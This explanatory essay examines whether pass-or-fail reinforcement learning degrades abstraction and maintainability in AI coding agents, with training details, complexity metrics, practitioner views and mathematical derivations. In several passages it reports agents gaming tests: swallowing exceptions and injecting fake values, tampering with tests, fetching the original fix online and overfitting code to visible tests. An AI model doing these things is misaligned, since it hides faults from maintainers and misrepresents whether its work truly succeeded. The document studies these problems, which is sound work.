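# Does pass-or-fail reinforcement learning erode abstraction and maintainability in AI-written code?

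## How coding agents are trained and what makes code maintainable

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading a codebase, editing files and running commands. Developers usually train the model in three stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text, including very large amounts of code written by people. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate chosen example solutions. During outcome reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward that depends only on the final result, usually whether the code passes a set of tests.

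A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change later. Rewarding a model for passing tests might therefore weaken the habits of good structure it learned from human code. It might also have no effect on those habits, or strengthen them, since tidy code is often easier to get right. Telling which of these happens requires knowing in some detail what the training rewards and what "good structure" means.

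### The training stages

Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows about how programs look. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the team took a general pretrained model and continued training it on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The data covered 370 programming languages and included about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. Whole repositories matter because good structure often shows only across files, as when one file defines a function that twenty others call. The team also trained on pull requests, which are patches (sets of changes to a codebase) that someone offers to a project for review. A model that learns to predict human code also learns from the plentiful badly organised code that people write.

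The examples for SFT come from more mixed sources. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples, all from public datasets. Many of those datasets contain answers generated by other models, including DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen team had a simulated user try to run the code in candidate answers and filtered out answers that did not work. So before reinforcement learning starts, a model may have imitated a good deal of machine-written code, some of it selected because it ran.

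Reinforcement learning then works on one task at a time. Suppose the repository holds a code-search tool that should skip files whose text encoding it cannot read, but crashes on them instead. A user has filed an issue (a written report of a problem) about the crash. Training on this task goes roughly as follows.

1. The training system starts an isolated copy of the repository, as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, and gives the model the text of the issue.
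2. The agent searches the files, edits some of them and runs commands. One complete attempt is a rollout, and rollouts can be long: in *SWE-Universe* (2026), Qwen researchers allowed up to 200 turns of interaction.
3. When the agent stops, the system runs tests that the agent has not seen. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Some of the hidden tests failed on the original code and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass.
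4. The reward is 1 if every test gives the required result and 0 if any does not. A training method such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several rollouts of the same task, then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely in future.

Many of these tasks come from real projects. The Qwen team split existing pull requests into a buggy state, the fix and the accompanying tests, then had an agent build a script to distinguish the buggy state from the fixed one. The team also planted bugs in working code, which produced about 800,000 more tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) similarly defines a task as a description, an environment to run the code, and a verifier with both kinds of test.

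SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has the same format. As *SERA* (2026) describes it, each task comes from a real issue and pull request in one of 12 popular Python repositories, and a patch counts as a solution if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset in which human annotators checked that the tasks are solvable and the tests valid. The usual score for a coding agent and the usual reward in its training therefore measure nearly the same thing. A model could improve on both while its code became harder to maintain.

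Several published training recipes use a strict 1-or-0 reward. Chang and colleagues give 1.0 if all tests pass and 0.0 otherwise, with no credit for intermediate steps and no model judging the code. *SWE-Universe* used the pass-or-fail signal directly as the reward and applied its method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then the developer's flagship model. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), describes DeepSWE, an open model rewarded only for verified completion of the task.

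Some training recipes give partial credit for partly working code. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a study of the open model Kimi K2.7 Code, the reward was the fraction of target checks that passed, or zero if the patch broke any existing behaviour. This reward still doesn't measure how the code is organised.

In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found other rewards in some of them, such as similarity to a reference solution or scores from a learned model of human preferences. But for fixing issues in repositories, they recommend running the tests as the primary reward wherever tests are available. They also acknowledge that code can behave correctly and still be hard to understand.

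A second limitation is that each task is rewarded separately, and the episode ends when the tests have run. If a patch makes next month's feature twice as hard to add, that extra difficulty doesn't affect the model's reward.

### Abstraction and maintainability

*Chapter 2* of SWEBOK, the software design chapter in the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the profession, defines abstraction as viewing something only in terms of the details that matter for the task at hand. In practice, programmers put a general idea in one reusable place, such as a function or an interface, instead of repeating it or hard-coding each case. An interface is a fixed set of operations that other code can call without knowing how they work inside. SWEBOK lists the separation of interface from implementation as a separate design principle. This separation lets programmers rewrite the implementation without changing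 the code that calls it.

ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard quoted by the software-quality site arc42, defines maintainability as a product's capability to be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Modifications include corrections, improvements and adaptation to new requirements. An older technical report that arc42 excerpts treats maintainability as an amount of work, and notes that the amount may depend on who does the work and their level of skill. Who maintains the code matters more than it used to, because the intended maintainer may now be another agent. Code that is hard for a person to read may or may not be difficult for a model that can read a thousand lines in seconds.

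The running example comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The task is to build a command-line tool that searches source files. The requirements arrive in five steps, and the agent does not know at the start what the later ones will be. At first the tool handles only Python files and searches for exact text or regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). The second step adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code, not just its text. The fourth adds more elaborate selection rules and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java.

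There are two ways to write the first version. One is to hard-code Python. Under the specification, the tool scans only files ending in `.py`, accepts only rules written for Python, and labels every match as Python in its output. A programmer can finish quickly by writing the word "python" into the code for each of these steps.

The other version builds a shared interface for parsers, which turn source text into a structure a program can work with. Each language has a small module that lists its file extensions and parses its files. The search code calls the interface and doesn't refer to any particular language.

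Both versions pass the first tests, which contain only Python, so both earn a 1 under a pass-or-fail reward. At the second step, an agent that hard-coded Python has to find and change every place that assumes it. The third step requires more changes, because matching the structure of code requires separate handling for each language. With the interface, adding Go should mostly mean adding a Go module. Orlanski and colleagues expect "cascading rewrites" for an agent that hard-codes the language at the start. They infer this from the design of the problem, and the amount of extra work would still have to be measured.

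An abstraction is also extra code that people have to read and maintain, and the interface would have brought no benefit if nobody had ever asked for a second language. Whether it was the better choice depends on requirements that did not exist when the agent wrote the code, which is part of why maintainability is so hard to put into a reward.

### Measuring the structure of code

Since future effort is hard to observe, researchers usually measure properties of the code as it stands. The best-known is cyclomatic complexity, which *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) introduced to identify parts of a program that would be hard to test or maintain. This metric counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which for ordinary structured code equals the number of conditions plus one.

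Here is a function that the hard-coded search tool might contain once JavaScript arrives.

```python
def language_of(path):
    if path.endswith(".py"):
        return "python"
    if path.endswith(".js") or path.endswith(".mjs"):
        return "javascript"
```

The function has two `if` statements, but the second joins two conditions with `or`, and each condition counts. Three conditions plus one gives a complexity of 4. Drawing the function as a graph gives the same number. The graph has six nodes (the three conditions, the two `return` statements and the exit) and eight edges. McCabe's formula for a single function is edges minus nodes plus two, so 8 − 6 + 2 = 4.

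McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 per module, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". The second step of the search task lists ten file extensions across its three languages. Writing them all in the style above takes ten conditions and gives a complexity of 11, just over the limit. The measure reflects a real difference in design here, because a lookup table from extensions to languages would replace the chain with one line and keep the complexity at 1 however many languages the tool supported.

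Cyclomatic complexity can also be lowered without making the code easier to extend. Python lets a programmer pass several endings to one `endswith` call, and doing so here cuts the complexity from 11 to 4 while leaving every language hard-coded. A high score can also be acceptable, since McCabe himself allowed functions over the limit when they simply chose among many independent cases, which fairly describes this one.

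Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, argue that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so beyond some point more decision logic leads to errors. McCabe's original evidence was informal. He analysed 24 troublesome subroutines from a real-time graphics system, some with a cyclomatic complexity above 50, and found that their ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. Later studies have often found that complex functions contain more defects. But complex functions also tend to be long, and comparisons between functions of similar size give much less consistent results.

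Two other measurements, duplication and static-analysis warnings, often accompany complexity. Duplication is the share of code that repeats other code in the same project, and it matters because a programmer who fixes a bug in one copy has to find the rest. Static-analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about patterns such as unused variables or redundant checks. Both measurements take little computation and apply equally to human and agent code.

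These measurements are only indirect signs of maintainability. For example, cutting a long function into ten arbitrary pieces lowers the complexity of each piece without making the program any easier to extend. A more direct approach is to give a person or an agent the next change to make, then record how much work it takes and how often the attempt fails. This takes far more effort, and it is hard to decide which future changes to test.

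### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose an agent submits the hard-coded search tool. To conclude that reinforcement learning has made the model worse at design, we would need separate evidence for three claims: that agent code is worse than human code, that it takes more work later, and that the training reward caused this.

To show that agent code is worse than human code, researchers need to compare the two on similar tasks, using measurements like those above or reviewers' judgement. Finding that agents duplicate more code would count as evidence, but it would not establish that the duplication makes later work harder. Such measurements are only loosely related to future effort, and nobody may ever need to change the duplicated parts.

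To show that agent code takes more work to change later, someone has to try making later changes to both agent code and some alternative. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. The model could have learned to hard-code from human repositories during pretraining, or from machine-written examples during SFT. The agent may have been asked only for a working program. It may also not have known something a human colleague would have, such as that support for other languages was already planned.

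Testing the claim about the reward requires a different comparison, either between the same model before and after outcome reinforcement learning or between two training runs that differ only in the reward. This claim could be true even if the other claims are false. For example, a model might write better code than the average programmer but worse code than it did before the last stage of training.

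Comparing a finished model with its pretrained base would not isolate the effect of one training stage, because there are many stages in between. The Rufus-Air recipe has eight stages, seven of them reinforcement learning, and every stage updates the same parameters. The model scored 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified just before the coding-agent stage and 67.8% just after it. After two more stages, one for web search and one for open-ended preferences, it scored 65.6% again.

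## Three answers to the question

People who build and use coding agents disagree about how pass-or-fail training affects code structure. Some think it erodes good coding habits. Others think those habits survive, and that agents write poor code for more ordinary reasons, such as sparse instructions. One can also argue that the training should improve structure, because badly organised code tends to fail tests. Most commenters were describing code they had read or a product they had built, and weren't trying to defend a theory of training. One of them has made remarks at different times that fit each of the three positions.

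### Erosion

The complaint that ties bad code most directly to reinforcement learning concerns error handling. When a program reaches an operation it cannot perform, such as dividing by zero, it normally raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Stopping is often right because it shows the programmer where the fault is. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote on X that he did not know what laboratories were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". He asked for better rewards in such cases and posted a mock example of an agent dividing one number by another. Someone replied that models will even "inject fake values to make sure the function can never fail".

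Karpathy did not say which rewards he thought responsible, but a pass-or-fail reward could plausibly have this effect. If the code crashes during the hidden tests, a test fails and the whole rollout gets a reward of 0. If the code catches every exception and continues, it may still return a result that passes. The clutter this adds doesn't lower the reward, because no test measures it. But when a real fault later produces a wrong number instead of an error message, a maintainer has to work out where the number came from.

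The same reasoning applies to structure in general. The reward doesn't reflect poor organisation or the problems it causes later, and training makes whatever passed more likely. If careless patches pass even slightly more often than careful ones, the model will drift towards carelessness over thousands of tasks. In the search tool, hard-coding Python takes fewer edits than designing a parser interface and leaves fewer places to make a mistake, so hard-coded attempts might well pass more often at the first step.

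FrontierCode, a benchmark whose tasks and grading criteria come from open-source maintainers, supplies a real pair of patches that behave identically. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a C++ project that printed warnings from many different places. The task was to write one helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. Some warnings ran to several lines, and here the maintainer and Claude Opus 4.8 went different ways. In simplified form:

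```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What the model wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, which the helper also uses, so both versions print the same text. They differ only if someone later changes the helper, say to send warnings to a log file. In the maintainer's version, the whole message would move to the file. In the model's version, the first line would move and the rest would stay on the screen. The helper existed to keep the choice of destination in one place, but the model's patch repeats that choice in every long warning. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, complained when announcing it that models write "sloppy code that works but isn't maintainable".

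Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, saw something similar on a larger scale when he reviewed a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Anthropic's Claude had written. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he wrote that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". For example, the optimiser re-read the text of assembly code instead of using an intermediate representation, a structured form of the program that compilers normally use for this purpose. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite, and the reports in its bug tracker seemed to confirm this. But Claude worked in a loop of tests and failures throughout the project, so it may have been fitting the code to those tests regardless of what its earlier training had rewarded.

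Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that every automatic check is a stand-in for what the user wants, and that unit tests, which check small pieces of code, "cover only a thin layer of intent". Users often cannot state their expectations fully until they see something that violates them. Training widens the gap, because the model learns to exploit any difference between passing the check and doing what the user meant. The team calls this "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". Its examples for test-based rewards are mostly forms of cheating, such as tampering with tests or finding the original fix online. Poor structure is a milder case, since a badly organised patch may still solve the task.

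Two companies that train coding models have made the same diagnosis and offered a remedy. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) says that models are "typically optimised to pass short-term tests" and that developers rarely train them on what matters to engineers in the long run, such as whether new code fits the existing architecture or degrades the system. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), published about three weeks after Karpathy's post, says the company taught its model to write "clean, maintainable code, not just code that passes tests". Cognition said one result was fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks, which handle errors. Both companies had a model to promote, but Cognition's choice of example suggests that Karpathy's complaint was common.

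### Indifference

A reward that ignores code structure doesn't necessarily damage it. If tidy and untidy patches pass equally often, training reinforces both, and the model should keep roughly the mix of habits it had after pretraining and SFT. On this account, agents write poor code partly because people do, and partly because they lack the information or opportunity to do better.

Karpathy's later remarks fit this account better than his 2025 post does. At an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, an interviewer asked him whether human taste and judgement would come to matter less. According to the transcript, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he hoped models would improve, but thought they currently didn't because "it's not part of the RL" and there was probably "no aesthetics cost or reward". He called the code bloated and full of copy-paste, with "awkward abstractions that are brittle". He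 was now blaming something the training left out, rather than something it did, as he had in the post. That omission would explain why code quality failed to improve, but not why it would get worse.

*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which Karpathy had a model draft and then published, gives a rough formula for where models become unusually capable. It multiplies how easily a computer can verify success, how much attention laboratories give the task in training, how much data covers it, and how much it is worth economically. Working code scores well on all four. Good structure is harder to verify and, if Karpathy is right, has had little attention in training. He used chess to show how quickly this can change. GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, largely, he thought, because someone at OpenAI had added a great deal of chess data to pretraining. He saw nothing fundamental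 to stop code quality improving, and thought the laboratories simply hadn't worked on it yet.

Some evidence also suggests that the structure models learn from human code survives reinforcement learning. The compiler that Lattner criticised had a classic compiler architecture from its first major commit. Its intermediate representation used concepts that any LLVM developer would recognise, and its major subsystems came with design documents that he thought "pretty amazing". He attributed this to the training data, which contains decades of compiler engineering, and called models "extraordinarily powerful distribution followers". Such a design would be surprising if reinforcement learning had stripped out the abstractions that models learn from people. However, compilers are a favourable case because textbooks and open-source projects describe their architecture in unusual detail.

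METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has warned against treating poor code as proof of poor ability. In March 2026 it found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches they reviewed, but it wrote that it did not claim to have found "a fundamental capability limitation". Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thought better prompting and elicitation (drawing out what a model can already do) would probably fix many of the remaining problems, including failures to follow a project's standards. If so, the same model could, without further training, write code that more maintainers would accept.

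Missing context can have a similar effect. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI had the company's coding agent, Codex, write all the code for an internal product of about a million lines. Progress was slow at first, "not because Codex was incapable, but because the environment was underspecified". The agent lacked tools and abstractions to build on, as well as knowledge that the engineers took for granted. If they had agreed on an architectural pattern in a chat thread, the agent had no way to find out, and neither would a new employee who joined three months later. The team moved such decisions into the repository, with a file of roughly 100 lines to direct the agent to them.

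Context can make code worse as well as better. Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the OpenAI team at first spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". A model that learned to imitate surrounding code during pretraining would copy poor patterns even if later training had not changed how it writes code.

### Structure pays for itself

The argument that test rewards favour good structure is based on task length. In a two-line bug fix, structure hardly matters. In a long rollout, the agent has to read, extend and repair code it wrote earlier in the same attempt. Some of the harm from poor structure then occurs before the tests run, so it affects the reward.

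Suppose the agent has to change a rule about which files to skip late in a task. If the rule sits in one function, the agent makes one edit. If the agent has copied the rule into ten places, it has to make ten edits, and under a pass-or-fail reward a single mistake can lose the whole reward. Suppose also that each edit has a 98% chance of being right and that mistakes are independent. The agent then succeeds 98% of the time with one copy and about 82% of the time with ten, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. After three such changes, the success rates fall to about 94% and 55%. GRPO would then reinforce well-organised rollouts more often. These numbers are invented, and the agent could also make a mistake when designing the shared function, but the advantage of having one copy grows with each later change to the rule.

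Several practitioners' observations support parts of this argument. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's best Codex model could work for an hour to "coherently restructure an entire code base". He attributed the "dramatic strides" in such areas partly to their commercial value and partly to rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether unit tests pass. Restructuring suits this kind of reward because the existing tests show whether the program still behaves as it did, though not whether the new structure is any better. Still, if Karpathy is right about the cause, training on tests has strengthened a skill that maintenance depends on.

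Good structure also seems to help agents work. Lattner says that agents can extend well-documented systems far more easily, while poorly structured systems "scale into confusion faster than ever". Lopopolo found that agents work best in codebases with strict boundaries and a predictable layout. The OpenAI team therefore divided each business area of its application into fixed layers, running from data types to the user interface. Dependencies between layers could run in only one direction, and automatic checks rejected any that didn't. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone such rules until they have hundreds of engineers, but the team needed them early because it was working with agents.

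If structure helps this much in ordinary work, it should also help during training, at least on long tasks. But in the OpenAI project, people chose the structure and automatic checks enforced it. Without those checks, Codex's code gradually became sloppier. So although the project is good evidence that agents benefit from structure, it gives much less support to the claim that their training has taught them to create it.

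Another answer is that agent code may look bad to people, but that this doesn't matter much. Lopopolo writes that the OpenAI team's code "does not always match human stylistic preferences, and that's okay", as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library when the original was hard for an agent to inspect. In one case, Codex wrote a small helper for running tasks in parallel that did much the same job as existing packages. The helper had complete test coverage and the agent could read all of it, though a reviewer who values reuse might still object.

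Agents can also clean up the code. Lopopolo's team replaced its Friday clean-ups with background Codex tasks that look for departures from the team's rules and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute. But the product was only five months old, and Lopopolo acknowledges that the team does not know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years. METR also raises the possibility that open-source projects will change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

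### Where the views disagree

Pass-or-fail training will push models towards poorly structured patches if those pass more often than well-structured ones, and away from them if they pass less often. If there is little difference, it should leave models' habits roughly unchanged. The effect could easily vary with the length of the task, since shortcuts might pass more often on small fixes and less often on large features.

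In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed rollouts from its model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks and flagged 30% of them because the agent had overfitted its code to the tests it could see. The flagged rollouts passed 51.6% of the time, against a baseline of 60.0%. The lower rate may be because agents overfit on hard tasks, which they would often have failed anyway. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and these averages do not show whether overfitted attempts do better or worse than others in that comparison. Overfitting is also only one kind of bad code, and a patch can solve the general problem while being badly organised.

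People also disagree about whether agent code makes later work harder, and much of that disagreement is about who will do the work. Cosine has human engineers in mind, while Lopopolo expects most of the maintainers to be agents. The OpenAI team's experience supports both sides to some extent. Its Friday clean-ups took up 20% of the working week until automation took over most of them. If agents can maintain their own code with little effort, training might still be eroding structure as people understand it, but the erosion would matter less.

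Karpathy, Lattner, and Lu and colleagues were all describing the output of finished models, so their remarks cannot show whether quality falls during training. If outcome reinforcement learning erodes quality, the same model should write worse-structured code at the end of that training than at the start. If good structure helps enough to justify the extra work, the code should improve, most of all in models trained on long tasks. Researchers at Xiaomi and Bristol have come closer to testing these predictions with training experiments.

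If quality does fall, the model may have lost the skill or may only use it less often. Developers could recover an unused skill with better instructions, as METR expects, but a lost one would need more training. While working on microGPT, his attempt to write the simplest possible program for training a language model, Karpathy kept prompting a model to simplify the code further, but according to *Andrej Karpathy*, it "just can't". The instructions for the `LOG_WARNING()` task were to use the new helper for every warning, but the model bypassed it for most of each long message. Explicit instructions therefore do not always produce good structure. But neither case shows that the models had lost the skill, since they might have failed in the same way before reinforcement learning.

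## How a pass-or-fail reward treats different solutions that all pass

Every solution that passes the tests gets the same reward, whether it hard-codes Python or builds a shared parser. Training can still change the balance between them, because solutions with equal rewards can gain probability at different speeds. The three derivations below use simplified models of training to work out when this happens. They show which way the reward pushes if nothing else interferes, so their results are predictions to test rather than descriptions of any company's training run.

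### The advantage in GRPO

GRPO compares rollouts by giving each one an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group's average. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version, which Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used to train Xiaomi's coding models, the advantage is:

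```
A = R − mean(R)
```

Suppose a model attempts the first step of the code-search task eight times and four attempts pass. One passing attempt builds a shared parser interface and the other three hard-code Python. The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5, so each pass gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and each failure gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, hard-coded Python | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
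| Passes, shared parser | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fails | 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here. Every passing rollout still gets the same advantage, now +1, and every failing one gets −1. As Dong and colleagues observe, this reward doesn't favor a clean, targeted patch over one with unnecessary changes.

Hard-coding collects three times as much total credit because it was three times as common to begin with. If each kind of solution grew in proportion to its current share, the ratio would stay at 3 to 1, so the larger total doesn't by itself mean that hard-coding will take over.

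The failed rollouts also affect which style is reinforced, because they have styles too. If three of the four failures hard-coded Python and one used a parser, each style's advantages would add up to zero. So the effect on style depends on how often each style fails, and on how the training method turns advantages into new probabilities.

### Derivation (a): a KL penalty preserves the mix of passing solutions

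Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the model moves away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Write ref(y) for the probability that the reference model produces solution y, π(y) for the new probability, and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise:

```
Σ π(y) R(y)  −  b Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ref(y) ]
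```

The left-hand sum is the mean reward and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one solution to another cannot improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must equal the same constant c for every solution:

```
R(y) − b log[ π(y) / ref(y) ] − b = c
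```

Solving for π(y) gives the reference probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/b), with a constant Z that makes everything add up to 1:

```
π(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z
```

Every passing solution has R = 1, so its probability is multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/b)/Z. That factor cancels when one passing solution is compared with another:

```
π(y₁) / π(y₂) = ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)
```

Suppose the eight rollouts reflect the reference model's true probabilities: 37.5% for passing hard-coded solutions, 12.5% for passing solutions with a shared parser, and 50% for failures. With b = 0.5, these become about 66%, 22% and 12%. As b shrinks towards zero, they approach 75%, 25% and 0%. The model fails less often, but passing hard-coded solutions remain three times as likely as passing solutions with a shared parser.

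*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the "filtered model" because it is the reference model with its failures discarded. Among distributions that produce only passing solutions, it is the closest to the reference model. On this account, pass-or-fail training would neither erode good structure nor improve it.

The same formula looks less reassuring if good structure was rare to start with. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal rewards and a weak penalty tend to produce a target with little variety. Weakening the penalty further doesn't make a rare passing solution more likely relative to a common one.

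If b is zero, the objective scores all passing solutions equally. Dymetman points out that a model that always gives one correct answer then scores the same as a model that keeps the full variety of correct answers. Which solutions the model ends up producing depends on the path that training takes.

### Derivation (b): plain policy gradient favours the commoner solution

A softmax model gives each possible solution a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

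```
pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)
```

Plain policy gradient changes the scores in whichever direction raises the mean reward, J, fastest. Since J = Σ pₖRₖ, differentiating with respect to zᵢ gives:

```
dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (Rᵢ − J)
```

Here t is training time in arbitrary units, not a number of steps. The term in brackets is the advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the model produces common solutions more often, so more rollouts push their scores up or down.

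The log of the ratio between two probabilities is simply the difference between their scores, z₁ − z₂. If both solutions always pass, then R₁ = R₂ = 1, and the log-ratio changes at the rate:

```
d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁(1 − J) − p₂(1 − J) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J)
```

This is positive whenever solution 1 is the more common one and some attempts still fail. In the example it equals (0.375 − 0.125) × 0.5 = 0.125, so hard-coding becomes more common relative to the shared parser, even though both get the same reward.

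The effect weakens as the model improves, because 1 − J, the share of attempts that fail, shrinks. In a numerical solution of the equations for this example, with all failures treated as one outcome, the ratio of hard-coded to shared-parser solutions rises from 3 to 1 at a pass rate of 50% to about 6.7 to 1 at 90% and about 20 to 1 at 99%. A model that started with a moderate preference for hard-coding would end with a strong one. If the shared parser had been more common at the start, its lead would have grown by the same amounts.

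In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this result. They describe it as a feedback loop in which a solution that is slightly ahead receives larger updates and so gets further ahead. They also used GRPO to train a program to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, and it ended up going mostly to one of them.

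Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rate or Fate?* by comparing GRPO to natural selection. In their model, whichever correct approach is most common at the start eventually displaces all the others. They trained a language model on Python programming tasks, but to test what happens when the reward is sometimes wrong, so those experiments are not direct evidence for this prediction.

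The best evidence that something like this happens in real language models comes from theorem proving. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For 800 training problems, they ranked the correct proofs by how likely the model had been to write them before training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of the likelier proofs, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. The trained model solved more problems than the original when both had up to 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had hundreds.

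He and colleagues attribute this bias towards likely solutions to the optimiser, since they see nothing inherent in GRPO's objective that would cause it. Their result shows that training can treat equally rewarded solutions very differently. But they measured individual proofs, and a programming style covers a huge number of different programs, so the result can't show which style training would favour.

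Derivations (a) and (b) are compatible because only the KL penalty reverses the drift. It pulls the model back towards the reference model and, in this idealised setting, would eventually restore the ratio to 3 to 1.

Some methods prevent the drift without a penalty. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group. In the example, each hard-coded pass would get 1 ÷ (3/8) ≈ 2.7 and the shared-parser pass would get 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8. After subtracting the new mean of 2, the three hard-coded passes would get a total of +2 and the single shared-parser pass would get +6. This helps here only because the well-structured solution is the rare one, and an equally rare but badly structured passing solution would get the same boost.

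### Derivation (c): small differences in pass rates can add up

The two solutions so far have always passed, but some attempts in a given style pass and others fail. Suppose hard-coded attempts pass 60% of the time and shared-parser attempts pass 50%.

The simplest case to work out uses the natural gradient, a variant that removes the extra factor of pᵢ from the scores. It leads to an equation from evolutionary game theory that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare with softmax policy gradient. Each style grows or shrinks according to how its pass rate, qᵢ, compares with the average:

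```
dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (qᵢ − J)
```

Dividing by pᵢ gives the rate of change of log pᵢ. Subtracting one style from the other removes J:

```
d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = q₁ − q₂ = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
```

If the pass rates stay fixed, the ratio of hard-coded to shared-parser attempts grows by a factor of exp(0.1t). At t = 20, this factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which would turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into 22 to 1. The factor does not depend on how common each style was at the start.

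If these are the only two styles, plain policy gradient moves in the same direction but more slowly, at a rate of 2p₁p₂(q₁ − q₂), which is 0.0375 for a 3-to-1 mix. The rate is zero if the styles pass equally often, even if one is much more common. This differs from derivation (b) because each style now includes failing solutions as well as passing ones. Being common helps a style only if the model can reinforce its passing solutions without also reinforcing its failing ones.

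The same distinction has a large effect on the KL optimum. Suppose first that the model can learn which hard-coded solutions pass and which fail, and likewise for shared parsers, perhaps because most failures come from bugs that it can learn to avoid. The formula from derivation (a) then applies to each individual solution, and adding up the solutions within each style multiplies the ratio of hard-coded to shared-parser attempts by:

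```
[0.6 × exp(1/b) + 0.4] / [0.5 × exp(1/b) + 0.5]
```

For small b, the exponentials dominate and this approaches 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 3.6 to 1 and then stops changing. Once nearly every attempt passes, switching styles can barely increase the model's reward.

Now suppose that the model cannot tell which attempts within a style will pass. The hidden tests might check a detail that the issue leaves open, for example. The model can then raise its reward only by using the more successful style more often. Each style behaves like a single solution with a reward equal to its pass rate, and the ratio is multiplied by:

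```
exp(0.6/b) / exp(0.5/b) = exp(0.1/b)
```

That is about 2.7 for b = 0.1 and about 148 for b = 0.02. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* explains that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. So a ten-point gap in pass rates could have a modest effect or almost eliminate one style, depending on b.

Real coding models presumably fall between these extremes, since they can learn to avoid some mistakes and not others. Dymetman shows what can go wrong in between with a very small model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 sequences pass. But the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't directly use the first symbol when choosing the last.

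The filtered model would keep all nine passing sequences in their original proportions, but this model cannot. When b = 0.2, this model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. When b = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Repeating a symbol is the easiest way for this limited model to pass reliably.

This suggests that training could favour whichever style a coding agent can carry out most reliably, even if that style was not the most common at first. The equivalent of repeating a symbol might be hard-coding on a short task, and writing a shared function on a long one.

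### When training would erode structure

These formulas give reason to expect pass-or-fail training to systematically erode structure only if badly structured solutions pass more often than well-structured ones, or are already more common among the solutions that pass.

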